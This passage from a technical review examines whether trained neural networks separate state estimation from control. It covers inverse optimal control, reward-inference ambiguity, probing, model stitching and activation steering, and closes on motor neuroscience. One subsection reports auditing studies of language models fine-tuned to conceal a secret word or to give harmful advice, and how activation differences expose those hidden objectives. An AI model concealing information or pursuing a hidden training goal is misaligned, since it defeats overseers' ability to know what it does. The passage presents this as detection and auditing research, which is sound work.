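and conclude that $A = B = 1$. The last gain is then $Q/(R+Q)$, so $Q$ and $R$ must be equal. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* proves that observers can recover the true dynamics and cost in this way, up to overall scale, if the gain varies enough and they know how the final cost relates to the running cost. Its error bounds deteriorate rapidly when the gain hardly changes. In the boat's case all the earlier gains lie between 0.6 and 0.618, so most of the information comes from the last two steps.

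Researchers could also distinguish the two crews by setting a deadline. On the last step, the first crew would respond to each metre in the sonar reading with 0.312 of thrust, and the second with 0.166. But a one-unit network trained on endless voyages has no input for a deadline, so researchers could not run this experiment on it.

### Planners and rewards

The inverse problem becomes much harder if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Observing the agent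 in more environments does not remove this ambiguity, although observing an optimal agent in enough different environments often removes ordinary ones.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any. Applied to a crew that holds its boat at the buoy, these are:

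- The crew wants nothing and applies its thrust rule regardless.
- The crew wants only to obey the rule and is good at getting what it wants immediately.
- The crew wants to disobey the rule and always chooses the action it likes least.

Any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, $(-p, -R)$. Here, the opposite explanation is that the crew hates being near the buoy but plans so badly that it always ends up there.

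Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

This argument may prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, though a "law" that listed every event would fit the data too. A planner and a reward contain more information than the behaviour, but they need not take longer to describe, because the sensible pair could be the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. But the opposite explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, since constructing it from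 the sensible pair takes only two minus signs.

Another response is to learn about the planner separately. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) even argues that biases help, because how people deviate from rationality carries additional information about what they want. Using this information requires a correct model of the biases, which behaviour alone does not provide.

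The two crews are a small example of the same problem. Suppose the gusts have a quarter of the variance of the sonar errors. The boat's behaviour could then come from a rational crew that cares a lot about distance, or from a crew that cares little about distance and trusts its sonar too much. Anyone who assumes that the crew's beliefs match the world will choose the first explanation. That assumption is normative, though a mild one, and it is more plausible for a network trained in those conditions than for one that has just been moved into them.

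Researchers can inspect a network's internals, which gives them more evidence than its behaviour alone. But even a complete record of its computations would not come with labels for beliefs and preferences.

### Four tests of a division in the mechanism

Barez and colleagues point out that explaining a network's behaviour requires knowing how its components affect one another, not just describing its activations in isolation. Saying that the mechanism is divided is also a causal claim, because it means that someone can change or move one part while the other keeps doing its job. Four tests can check for this, but each can give misleading results.

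#### Changing the cost

Researchers can retrain the agent on a new objective and see which parts change. In a controller with separate parts, only the control law should change. The table shows what changes in the first crew's controller and in the one-unit network that imitates it.

| Change | $K$ | $L$ | Weight on previous thrust | Weight on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.828 | 0.390 | 0.105 | −0.323 |
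| distance costs a quarter as much | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.233 | −0.241 |
| sonar errors have a quarter of the variance | 0.828 | 0.618 | 0.066 | −0.512 |

Either change alters both of the network's weights. If part of a larger network stayed the same when researchers changed the cost, this would show that the part does not depend on the differences between the costs they tried. The part that changed may contain more than the goal, since $K$ also depends on the dynamics. A network can also fail this test even though it has a division, because retraining may have changed the coordinates of the hidden state without changing its content, or the new goal may have led the agent to different data.

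#### Looking for the cost in the estimator

Researchers can train many agents on different costs and try to predict each agent's cost from the activity of its supposed estimator. They have to feed every agent the same readings and actions. In ordinary use, a crew that cares more about distance stays closer to the buoy, so researchers could predict its cost even from the estimates of a perfect Kalman filter.

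If the prediction fails, a better method might still succeed. A part that does nothing would also pass, so the researchers have to confirm that the supposed estimator tracks the state. If the prediction succeeds, the agent may still have a separate estimator. The risk-sensitive filter and the crew with limited attention both had separate estimators that depended on the cost.

#### Transplanting a part

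If two agents have the same kind of division, one agent's estimator should work with the other's control law. Alazard's launcher shows why the implementation matters. Halfway through a flight, the launcher switches to a second controller, which starts from the two numbers stored by the first. Both controllers use these numbers as estimates of the angle and its rate of change in the rewritten versions, but the numbers have no such shared meaning in the original ones.

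Alazard also blended the first controller into the second over 5 seconds by interpolating between their matrices. The blend failed to stabilise the launcher between 0.1 and 4.6 seconds with the original versions, but stabilised it throughout with the rewritten ones. Each controller on its own behaved the same in both versions, so only the implementation can explain the difference.

Two networks rarely use the same coordinates, so researchers have to fit a translation between them. The translation should be simple, because a flexible one could learn to do the estimating itself. A successful transplant shows that the two parts are interchangeable, but not that this is the only way to divide the network.

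Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how serious that last problem can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They proposed two different algorithms for the task and searched every subset of units for places where each might be running. They used a causal test, which required that replacing an intermediate value in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as replacing the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places. A larger network offers many more places to search, so a researcher who finds an estimator should also test rival divisions.

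#### Reusing a part for a new goal

Researchers can freeze the estimator, set a new goal and train only a new control law. Alazard does something similar with a third controller, designed only to resist disturbances. Once this controller is written as an estimator and a control law, an engineer can make it follow a target by giving the control law the difference between the estimated and desired states. The target does not affect the estimation error.

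If the agent then performs about as well as one trained entirely on the new goal, the frozen part must contain what that goal requires. But Wang, He and Jin's agents could often manage with an untrained memory, so the agent should be compared with one whose frozen part is random and the same size. The result also depends on the new goal. An estimator that tracked only the boat's distance from the buoy would pass easily if the new goal changed only the penalty for using fuel, but would fail if the new goal were to face north.

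## What has been found inside networks trained end to end

Researchers can decode the state of the world from many trained networks. They have rarely tested whether the part that holds this information could still work if the rest of the network changed, and there is little evidence that a clean division arises without a designer's help.

### Being able to represent a filter

Goel and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can match a Kalman filter's estimates as closely as desired, however long the run. A controller built on this transformer can also come arbitrarily close to the optimal LQG cost. The transformer's attention layer averages several recent Kalman updates, giving the most weight to those closest to the latest one. Goel and Bartlett constructed the network by hand using $A$,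 $C$ and $L$. They leave open whether training would find such a network.

A network can learn to estimate a system's state accurately on short runs without learning the Kalman filter's rule. In *KalmanNet*, Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary recurrent network on 20-step runs of a linear system. Its mean squared error was about 26% higher than the filter's on new runs of the same length, and about 100 million times higher on runs of 200 steps. Another network, which received a prediction from the known dynamics and took differences between signals as its input, stayed within about 1% of the filter's error at both lengths.

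Accuracy also depends on the type of network. In *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 runs of a point moving in a circle and tested them on runs twice as long. An ordinary recurrent network had 67 times the error of the optimal filter. Mamba, a newer design with less than a third as many parameters, had only 28% more error than the filter. Mamba's low error doesn't show that it has separate prediction and correction steps.

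### Beliefs that nobody asked for

Some networks have learned to represent beliefs about hidden states they never saw in training. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examined transformers trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from a known random process. If the process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal predictor can reach may form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's final activations closely reproduced this fractal.

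A transformer's attention layer processes a sequence in parallel, so it cannot apply Bayes' rule one step at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to respect this limit. The modified equations predicted the attention patterns and embedding vectors of trained transformers in detail, which is stronger evidence of an estimator than a successful probe. But the networks had no reward and took no actions, so they had no control law for the estimator to be separate from.

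In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network solely to predict future reward from a stream of observations, and found that its activity came to resemble beliefs.

Lambrechts measured how much information about the belief is in the hidden states of networks trained end to end. In one task, the agent sees a clue at the start of a long corridor and has to turn the correct way at the far end. In a corridor of length 50, a complete belief contains 6.67 bits. The best networks' hidden states contained about 6.5 bits of this information, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

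This is more than the agent needs to choose actions. If it can recognise the end of the corridor, it only has to remember the one-bit clue. But the network was also trained to predict future reward, and because later rewards count for less, that prediction depends on how far the agent still has to go. What a network tracks therefore depends on its whole training objective, which can require it to track quantities that never affect its choices.

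The networks gradually lost information about irrelevant variables, but not all of it. When the task included four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant variables varied more. The hidden states also kept changing long after the agent's behaviour had become optimal.

### An estimate that appears when control needs it

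Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, followed a recurrent network of 100 units as it learned to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. Like the boat's sonar, its input gave the position but not the speed. Learning had three stages:

1. The network learned to push against its current position. The error fell quickly, but the mass swung back and forth with growing amplitude.
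2. The error stayed nearly level while the network's recurrent weights changed. By the end of this stage, the network had inferred enough about speed for the swings to die out.
3. The network refined its control until the mass reached the target quickly without swinging.

A boat with the same dynamics shows why a controller needs more than the current position. If the thrust is $-0.1$ times the position, the swings grow by about 5% per step. If the controller also subtracts 0.5 times the change in position since the last reading, the swings shrink by about 19% per step, but it has to remember one number, the previous position.

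Ger and Barak found that training often left the recurrent weights with a very simple structure. In their linear analysis of this case, the network remembers a single weighted sum of past positions, and its action is a weighted sum of that memory and the latest position. For the boat, the thrust would be

$$u_t = -0.6y_t + 0.5y_{t-1}.$$

A linear probe could recover the recent change in position from $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$. But the network can compute the thrust directly from these two numbers without first estimating speed, even though the task requires information about speed.

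The same network learned differently when it was trained only to imitate a trained controller's responses to random inputs. Its imitation kept improving, but its performance on the real task temporarily became much worse, because small errors in its actions on that task could affect its later inputs.

### A hidden state in the coordinates of the goal

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, suggest that a recurrent network's hidden state represents the *co-state*, the gradient of the optimal future cost with respect to the state. The co-state measures how much each state variable matters now. If the lowest future cost from state $x$ is $\tfrac12x^\top Px$, the co-state is $Px$. In LQG problems, the hidden state could therefore be

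$$h = P\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the Kalman estimate. In continuous time, it follows

$$\dot h = PLy + P(A - LC - BR^{-1}B^\top P)P^{-1}h.$$

The filter gain $L$ depends on the noise and $P$ depends on the cost, but both now appear in the same update. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that estimation and control share coordinates instead of forming two stages.

For example, suppose the crew believes that the boat is 2 metres east of the buoy and drifting east at 1 metre per step. With a cost of $\tfrac12(p^2 + v^2 + u^2)$ at each step, where $p$ is position, $v$ speed and $u$ thrust, $h$ is (8.3, 9.4). If the weight on $p^2$ is four times as large, the same estimate gives (25.5, 21.3). A probe fitted to the first controller would decode the second controller's belief as 8.4 metres east, drifting east at 0.3 metres per step. Researchers comparing the two could think that the estimator had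 changed, although only the owner's preferences had.

If $P$ is invertible, $P\hat x$ is just $\hat x$ in different coordinates, and a new probe could recover $\hat x$ exactly. But $P$ is zero for variables that never affect the cost, such as those of an irrelevant second boat, so $P\hat x$ omits them.

The derivation shows that a network could store its estimate this way, but not that training leads it to do so. Linear problems cannot show whether it does, because a linear probe that can recover $\hat x$ can recover $P\hat x$ equally well. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a nonlinear model of a rhythmically firing nerve cell, in which the controller observes only the voltage and has to bring the cell to rest. They computed 500 optimal trajectories with their co-states, trained each type of network from ten random starting points, and fitted a linear formula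 to predict the co-state from the hidden state.

They also fitted a linear map from the *true state* to the co-state. It explained only 0.870 of the variation in the co-state, because the co-state is a nonlinear function of the state. A hidden state that contained only the true state, in linear form, could not score above 0.870. A higher score means that the hidden state also contains information about the co-state that no weighted sum of the state variables provides.

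For three of the six network types, the table shows how much of the variation a linear formula explained. LSTM and GRU are older designs, and S6 is the recurrent part of Mamba. The co-state loss is an extra training objective that pushes the hidden state toward the gradient of the agent's predictions of future reward.

| Network | Co-state, reward only | Co-state, with co-state loss | State, reward only | State, with co-state loss |
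|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | 0.932 | 0.810 | 0.971 |
| GRU | 0.870 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.985 |
| S6 | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.974 |

Only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling when trained on reward alone, but five of the six types did with the extra loss. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated the ceiling for the states that each network visited, and the GRU scored 0.088 above its recalculated ceiling. The extra loss also raised the rewards of all three networks in the table when they controlled simulated humanoid robots, though S6 improved only slightly. So networks can learn to represent co-states, but most didn't when trained only to earn reward.

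A probe score above the ceiling does not show that the network represents a co-state, because a weighted sum of 64 nonlinear units might exceed the ceiling even in a frozen random network. Running the probe on such a network would be a useful comparison. If the trained network does represent a co-state, it is less likely that the goal and the world model can be found separately, because a co-state depends on both.

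### Values and the actions they should lead to

Value, or expected future reward, combines goal and dynamics in the same way. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed one feature at a time in scenes from Crafter, a survival game, and recorded how a trained agent's value estimates changed. They conclude that the agent's value estimator had formed a world model. But if an added obstacle lowers the value, the drop reflects both what the agent expects to happen and how much that affects its reward. Letcher and colleagues needed values for several goals to determine the dynamics.

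An agent may also fail to act on values that a probe can read. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate small grids where they could see only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe ranked the possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in fewer than 2% of situations.

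Some of this gap may be due to the probe, which was trained on the correct answers for 1,200 maps. But the models also seemed to make little use of the direction it had found, since pushing the activations along that direction had small and inconsistent effects on their choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations changed when a square was blocked instead of free. Interventions based on those changes influenced the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers. When the researchers used the probe to choose which action to favour and this method to push the model toward it, one model's average reward in a simulated online shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

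Such a gap between estimate and action is a kind of separation, but it isn't useful to an engineer, who needs the control law to use the estimate.

### Divisions that designers built in

Designers can also divide a network before training it. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual hidden state with two parts, one meant to represent what the agent believes and the other how uncertain it is. The policy takes both as input. Whether the first part behaves like an average and the second like an uncertainty, as the designer intended, depends on what training rewards.

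In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) guaranteed a correct division between estimation and control by keeping the estimator outside the network. A fixed program represented the belief as a weighted set of possible states, and an encoder compressed this set into a list of numbers for the policy. They varied only the encoder and how they trained it, across eight tasks with five training runs per condition.

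In one task, the agent had to identify a hidden whole number from 1 to 50. Each observation was a nearby number with the same parity as the hidden one. The agent succeeded 22% of the time when the researchers trained its encoder together with the policy. The success rate was 62% when they first trained the encoder to reconstruct the whole belief and then froze it, and 87% when they first trained it to output the probability of each number.

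In another group of tasks, the belief described the locations of five survivors with radio beacons. The same encoder, trained to reconstruct the belief, was good enough for an agent that had to visit all five, but helped little when the agent had to go straight to the one whose beacon transmitted least often. Both agents received the same kind of belief but had to compare different things in it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat the encoder as part of the control design. Even when the estimator is completely separate, the step that connects it to the policy may need to change with the goal.

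*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) compares networks divided into modules with undivided ones. The agents steered toward a target 1 to 4 metres away that vanished after 0.3 seconds, and earned a reward for stopping within 65 centimetres of it. They had no landmarks, so they had to work out their position from noisy readings of their speed and a copy of their last command.

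Each agent had an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward and used this to train the actor. The actor and critic were each either an undivided recurrent network or a recurrent module followed by a module without memory. Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations from eight random starting points.

When a network is divided into a recurrent module followed by one without memory, the recurrent module has to estimate the state, because only it can combine readings over time. In the critic, the recurrent module cannot compute the value of a proposed action, because only the second module receives that action. But nothing in the design prevents the actor's recurrent module from also choosing the action, which is meant to be the control module's job.

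During training, the random error in the effect of a command had twice the standard deviation of the error in a speed reading. A Kalman filter would therefore give the reading a weight of

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.8$$

and the prediction from the command a weight of 0.2. To find out what the agents relied on, Zhang and colleagues increased each kind of noise after training and measured how much performance suffered. The fully divided agent responded like an extended Kalman filter (a version for nonlinear systems) with the correct weights. Agents with undivided critics responded more like a filter that trusted the noisier predictions too much. Much longer training improved their estimates, so an undivided network was not incapable of learning better weights.

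The weights affected performance when the researchers made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as powerful without retraining the agents. Suppose a command that used to produce speed $v$ now produces $2v$. With the correct weights, an agent estimates its speed as $0.8 \times 2v + 0.2v = 1.8v$. If it is aiming for a target 4 metres away, it stops after 4.4 metres, which is still close enough for a reward. With the weights reversed, it estimates $1.2v$ and stops after 6.7 metres. In the experiment, agents with undivided critics made larger errors, and the positions decoded from their recurrent units were less accurate. But this test favours agents that rely on their speed readings, and Zhang and colleagues note that the undivided agent's weights could be better for other tasks.

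It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from dividing the actor, the network that chooses actions. Dividing the critic, which is used only during training, was crucial. When trained with an undivided critic, an actor with a ready-made extended Kalman filter still steered less efficiently than the fully divided agent. A better training signal may therefore explain much of the advantage.

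All four kinds of agent learned the original task, so the task did not require the built-in division. The undivided networks' worse performance on new tasks cannot show whether they developed a division of their own. Every agent had the same reward, so the experiment did not test whether even the divided agent's recurrent module would have learned the same estimate for another goal.

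## Comparing agents trained on different rewards

A probe cannot detect a goal that never varies, so researchers can train several agents with the same environment, architecture and algorithm but different rewards. If the agents worked like LQG controllers, they would have the same estimator and differ only in their control laws.

The comparison has five steps:

1. Train several agents on each reward, starting from different random weights (different *seeds*).
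2. Feed all the agents the same sequences of observations and record their activations.
3. Align the recordings, since each network may use its own coordinates.
4. Separate what all the agents share from what varies with the reward.
5. Change the reward-specific part and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Why the algorithm has to stay the same

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two identical networks on the same maze with the same reward, one with DQN, which learns how much reward each action will bring, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both agents solved the maze. The DQN agent had similar activity in places that were equivalent by symmetry, such as mirror-image corridors equally far from the goal, while the PPO agent had similar activity wherever the best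 action was the same.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but uses data from its current policy, as PPO does. The SARSA network's activity was organised like DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference between DQN and PPO. Someone who compared a DQN agent trained on one reward with a PPO agent trained on another could easily mistake the effect of the learning objective for an effect of the reward.

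Even if every agent is trained with PPO, a different reward changes the best action in many places. This change alone could reorganise the agent's activity, whether or not the network represents a goal.

### Same inputs, different coordinates

Agents trained on different rewards go to different places, and replaying the same observations and past actions to every agent controls for this. But *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that fixed inputs can weaken an agent's representations and could hide some of them completely. Replay also cannot correct for an agent's lack of training in places it never visited, where its estimator may be poor.

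Mismatched internal coordinates are a problem even between agents trained on the same reward. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained agents to drive a simulated car from images. They then joined one agent's image-processing layers (its *encoder*) to another agent's remaining layers (its *controller*). When the two agents differed only in their random seeds, the combination scored 175 on average, compared with 829 for intact agents.

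The usual remedy is to fit a map from one agent's activations $h$ to the other's activations $h'$ at the same moments:

$$h' \approx Th + c.$$

The differences a comparison detects depend on which maps $T$ is allowed to be. Suppose two agents track the same independent positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1. One agent stores $(3x_1, x_2)$ because errors in $x_1$ reduce its reward more, and the other stores $(x_1, 3x_2)$. If $T$ can be any matrix, it can undo the scaling and match the agents perfectly. If $T$ can only rotate or reflect, the best map explains only 20% of the variance. An unrestricted $T$ therefore tests whether two agents hold the same information, while a restricted $T$ also detects differences in how heavily they weight it.

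Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar each agent's activity was between every pair of places, using a measure that stays the same when the coordinates are rotated. This let them avoid fitting a map.

### Separating the reward from the seed

If aligned activity matches 90% of the variance between agents trained on the same reward and 75% between agents trained on different rewards, only the 15-point gap is evidence that the reward has an effect. Different seeds alone account for the other 10 points of unmatched variance.

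The number of agents limits how convincing such a gap can be. With five seeds for each of two rewards, there are 126 ways to divide the ten agents into two groups of five, so the true division would produce the largest gap by chance one time in 126. With three seeds per reward there are only ten possible divisions, so even the clearest result would happen by chance one time in ten.

Researchers can find out which features differ between two models by using a *crosscoder*, a network that describes both models' activations with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features matter in both models and some in only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders use their few active features on what the models share and so miss small changes from fine-tuning. Its method reserves 80% of the list for features that need not be shared. According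 to *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), the standard method also overestimates shared structure when two models' activations are very different. A finding that agents with different rewards share nearly all their features could therefore be an artefact of the method.

### Where a difference may lie

If the controls hold, researchers can conclude that the reward caused the difference. That difference may still lie in perception, value or policy, so it is not yet evidence that they have found a representation of the goal.

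*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes an agent on a three-by-three grid that earns a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is always correct, so the agent can earn the maximum reward without telling the squares apart. If the reward is in the middle column instead, the agent has to know whether it is to the left or right of that column. Agents trained on these two rewards could differ in what they perceive even if neither stores a description of its target.

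Value, or expected future reward, is a likely source of false positives. Suppose one boat is rewarded at a western buoy and another at an eastern buoy. Activity that rises as the boat moves west, but only in the first boat, might represent either its target or its value. To distinguish them, researchers could lengthen the trip by placing a barrier in front of the western buoy. This would lower the value without changing the target, so activity that also falls probably represents value.

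A difference in policy may reflect only a different habit. Researchers could test for this by moving the buoy, as psychologists move the water in a rat's maze, or by taking the activity that differs between two agents and transferring it from one to the other.

Such interventions need their own controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors to language models' activations to make them perform a particular task. It scored the effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the activations at all later layers with those for the target task. In a Llama model, the target task's vector scored 0.82 and another task's vector scored −0.03. In a Qwen model, the target task's vector scored 0.54, but the other task's vector scored 0.67. A random vector of the same size scored 0.18, so a comparison with random vectors alone would have made the Qwen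 result look specific to the task. For the boat, adding the "western buoy" difference should send it west, but adding a "northern buoy" difference should not.

### Joining agents with different rewards

A later paper, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), aligned the encoders before joining them to other agents' controllers. One of the controllers came from agents trained with a different reward, which penalised speeding and removed the usual penalty for each step. These agents' episodes were also three times as long. The encoders apparently came from agents with the standard reward. The table shows average scores for encoders trained on a track with green grass.

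| Controller | Joined without alignment | Joined after alignment | Controller's own agents, intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard reward, different seed | 175 | 822 | 829 |
| slow-driving reward | 148 | 764 | 996 |

After alignment, an encoder trained for fast driving supplied most of the information the slow-driving controller needed. The remaining drop in score is larger than for the standard reward, but the reward may not be the cause. Testing this would require a baseline that the results do not include, a slow-driving controller joined to the encoder of another slow-driving agent. The scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 287 for the slow-driving combination.

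An untrained encoder would be another useful comparison. The encoder processes images but doesn't choose actions, so this experiment mainly tests for differences in perception. The rest of the network could still combine the goal with a model of how the car moves.

The car can recover from small errors, which may have helped. In a simulated moon landing under normal gravity, aligned combinations scored between 8 and 52, compared with around 200 for intact agents. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that slight misalignments were enough to cause crashes.

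### Agents trained to reach different objects

The maze experiments by Brown and Young are the largest such comparison here, though they compare the agents' behaviour rather than their activations. Twelve of the 108 agents each had a single target, with one of three colours and one of four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these, eight of each, trained further on a red or black object. All the agents used PPO and the same type of network, with 4.8 million weights.

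The tests used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes with every possible pair, or 27,600 in total. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

To explain these preferences, Brown and Young built a model in which each training stage raises the value of the current target to a fixed level. The target's colour and shape share the increase, and the feature that the network learns more easily gets more of it. In the fitted model, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross gets about 33% of the target's value from the colour and 67% from the shape.

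If the agent instead trains on a red diamond first, the red cross already has 42% of the required value when the second stage begins, mostly because it is red. Training adds the other 58%, and about 75% of the cross's final value comes from its colour and 25% from its shape. This agent should generalise mainly to red objects and the other mainly to crosses, even though both last trained on the same reward. Brown and Young also observed that when two successive targets shared a feature, their agents valued that feature more and the new one less.

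The model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It predicted the more frequent choice in 88% of the pairings with a clear preference, compared with 77% for a version that ignored the earlier target. A fair comparison of rewards therefore has to keep the whole training history the same, not just the last stage.

The copies are well suited to a comparison of activations because each group of eight started its second stage from the same weights, which should make the activations easier to align. But Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so there is no same-reward baseline, although patterns that recur across many targets partly make up for this. The behavioural scores also can't show where a preference comes from. If an agent goes to crosses of every colour, its goal may not depend on colour, or its image-processing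 layers may not have passed the colour on.

### One agent with many goals

Another way to avoid the alignment problem is to compare goals within a single network. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a huge variety of games in XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds. The agent's input included its goal, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one. One module processed the goal, a memory module processed the observations, and a third module combined the two.

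The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes, grouped similar activations in each module and tested whether they could guess facts about the situation from an activation's group. They counted a fact as present if their guesses were at least 80% accurate, giving equal weight to true and false cases.

| Fact | Goal module | Memory module | Combining module |
|---|---|---|---|
| how many alternative ways there are to meet the goal | yes | not compared here | no |
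| whether the episode has just begun | no | yes | yes |
| whether the agent is holding an object | no | yes | yes |

Some details of the goal were readable where the goal entered the network but not after the network had combined it with the observations, so a researcher who looked only at the later module could have missed them. However, this method can miss information that is present in a less prominent form.

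The agent's activity also showed whether it was earning a reward, even though it never received the reward as an input and had to infer this from what it saw and its goal. A feature like this would differ between agents with different rewards, but it tracks whether the goal has been met and does not specify the goal.

Stooke and colleagues also changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well as when they erased its memory at the moment of the change. Memories formed under the old goal evidently did not hinder the agent in pursuing the new one, but they did not help much either. An agent that had stored a goal-independent map of its surroundings might have benefited from keeping its memory.

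The designers built the separate goal module, so XLand does not show that training creates one. It also does not show how a network stores a goal it never receives as an input.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned language model starts with the original model's weights, so researchers can often subtract one model's activations from the other's without first aligning the two sets. The following studies compare models trained on different texts rather than different rewards.

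In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models before and after fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI auditor given these results and allowed five questions to the model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, but with 50 questions, it did so in 39%.

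These traces may be a side effect of narrow training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned models' activations with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training texts, but two of the three tested got better at predicting unrelated text, which is a sign of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none.

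In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a network that describes activations in words to examine models trained to conceal a secret word, on prompts unrelated to that word. As a control, they checked how often each model's description mentioned the other models' secrets. Most secrets came up far more often for the right model, but "book" came up frequently for all of them, so its appearance was weak evidence that a model was concealing it. After further training on other models' activation differences, the describing network named the right word 36% of the time for one family of models, up from 9%, while the rates for wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For another family, the rate for the right word rose only from 6% to 10%.

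The method worked less well on three models trained on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. An auditor that used the descriptions averaged 2.7 out of 5 for identifying the training objective, compared with 1.8 for one that could only question the models and 3.6 for one that used Minder and colleagues' method. The descriptions tended to mention the style of the text and sometimes its subject, such as investing, but the auditor rarely concluded from them that the advice was harmful.

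A model trained on risky financial advice differs from the original model in subject matter as well as in what it recommends. Comparing it instead with a model trained from the same starting weights on sound financial advice in the same style would remove most of the difference in subject matter. The remaining differences would be more likely to concern the objective.

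## Estimation and control in the motor system of the brain

Brains also control bodies without a designer who assigns a job to each part. Neuroscientists can't retrain a person from scratch on another reward, but they can change what counts as a successful movement or the forces on the arm, and see what else changes. Much of this work models the brain as an LQG controller.

### Optimal feedback control

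In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) tried to explain why people reach their goals reliably although they rarely make the same movement twice. In their theory, the brain keeps estimating the state of the body and responds to each estimate in the way that best serves the goal, rather than planning a path and sticking to it.

As in an LQG controller, the estimate combines sensory signals (here from the eyes, skin and muscles) with a prediction, and the control gains depend on the penalties for missing the target and for effort. A *forward model* makes the prediction from a copy of the latest motor command, called an *efference copy*. The brain needs the prediction because sensory signals arrive late.

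It follows that the brain should correct a deviation only if it threatens the goal. Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* illustrates it with a boat crew, which should correct for gusts more vigorously in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

Suppose a hand is $x$ centimetres to one side of its path and has time for one sideways correction $u$. If the cost is $q(x+u)^2 + ru^2$, the best correction is

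$$u = -\frac{q}{q+r}\,x.$$

For a narrow target, with $q = 9$ and $r = 1$, the hand should correct 90% of the deviation. For a target so wide that the deviation doesn't matter, $q$ is zero and the hand should correct none of it. The estimate of $x$ is the same in both cases.

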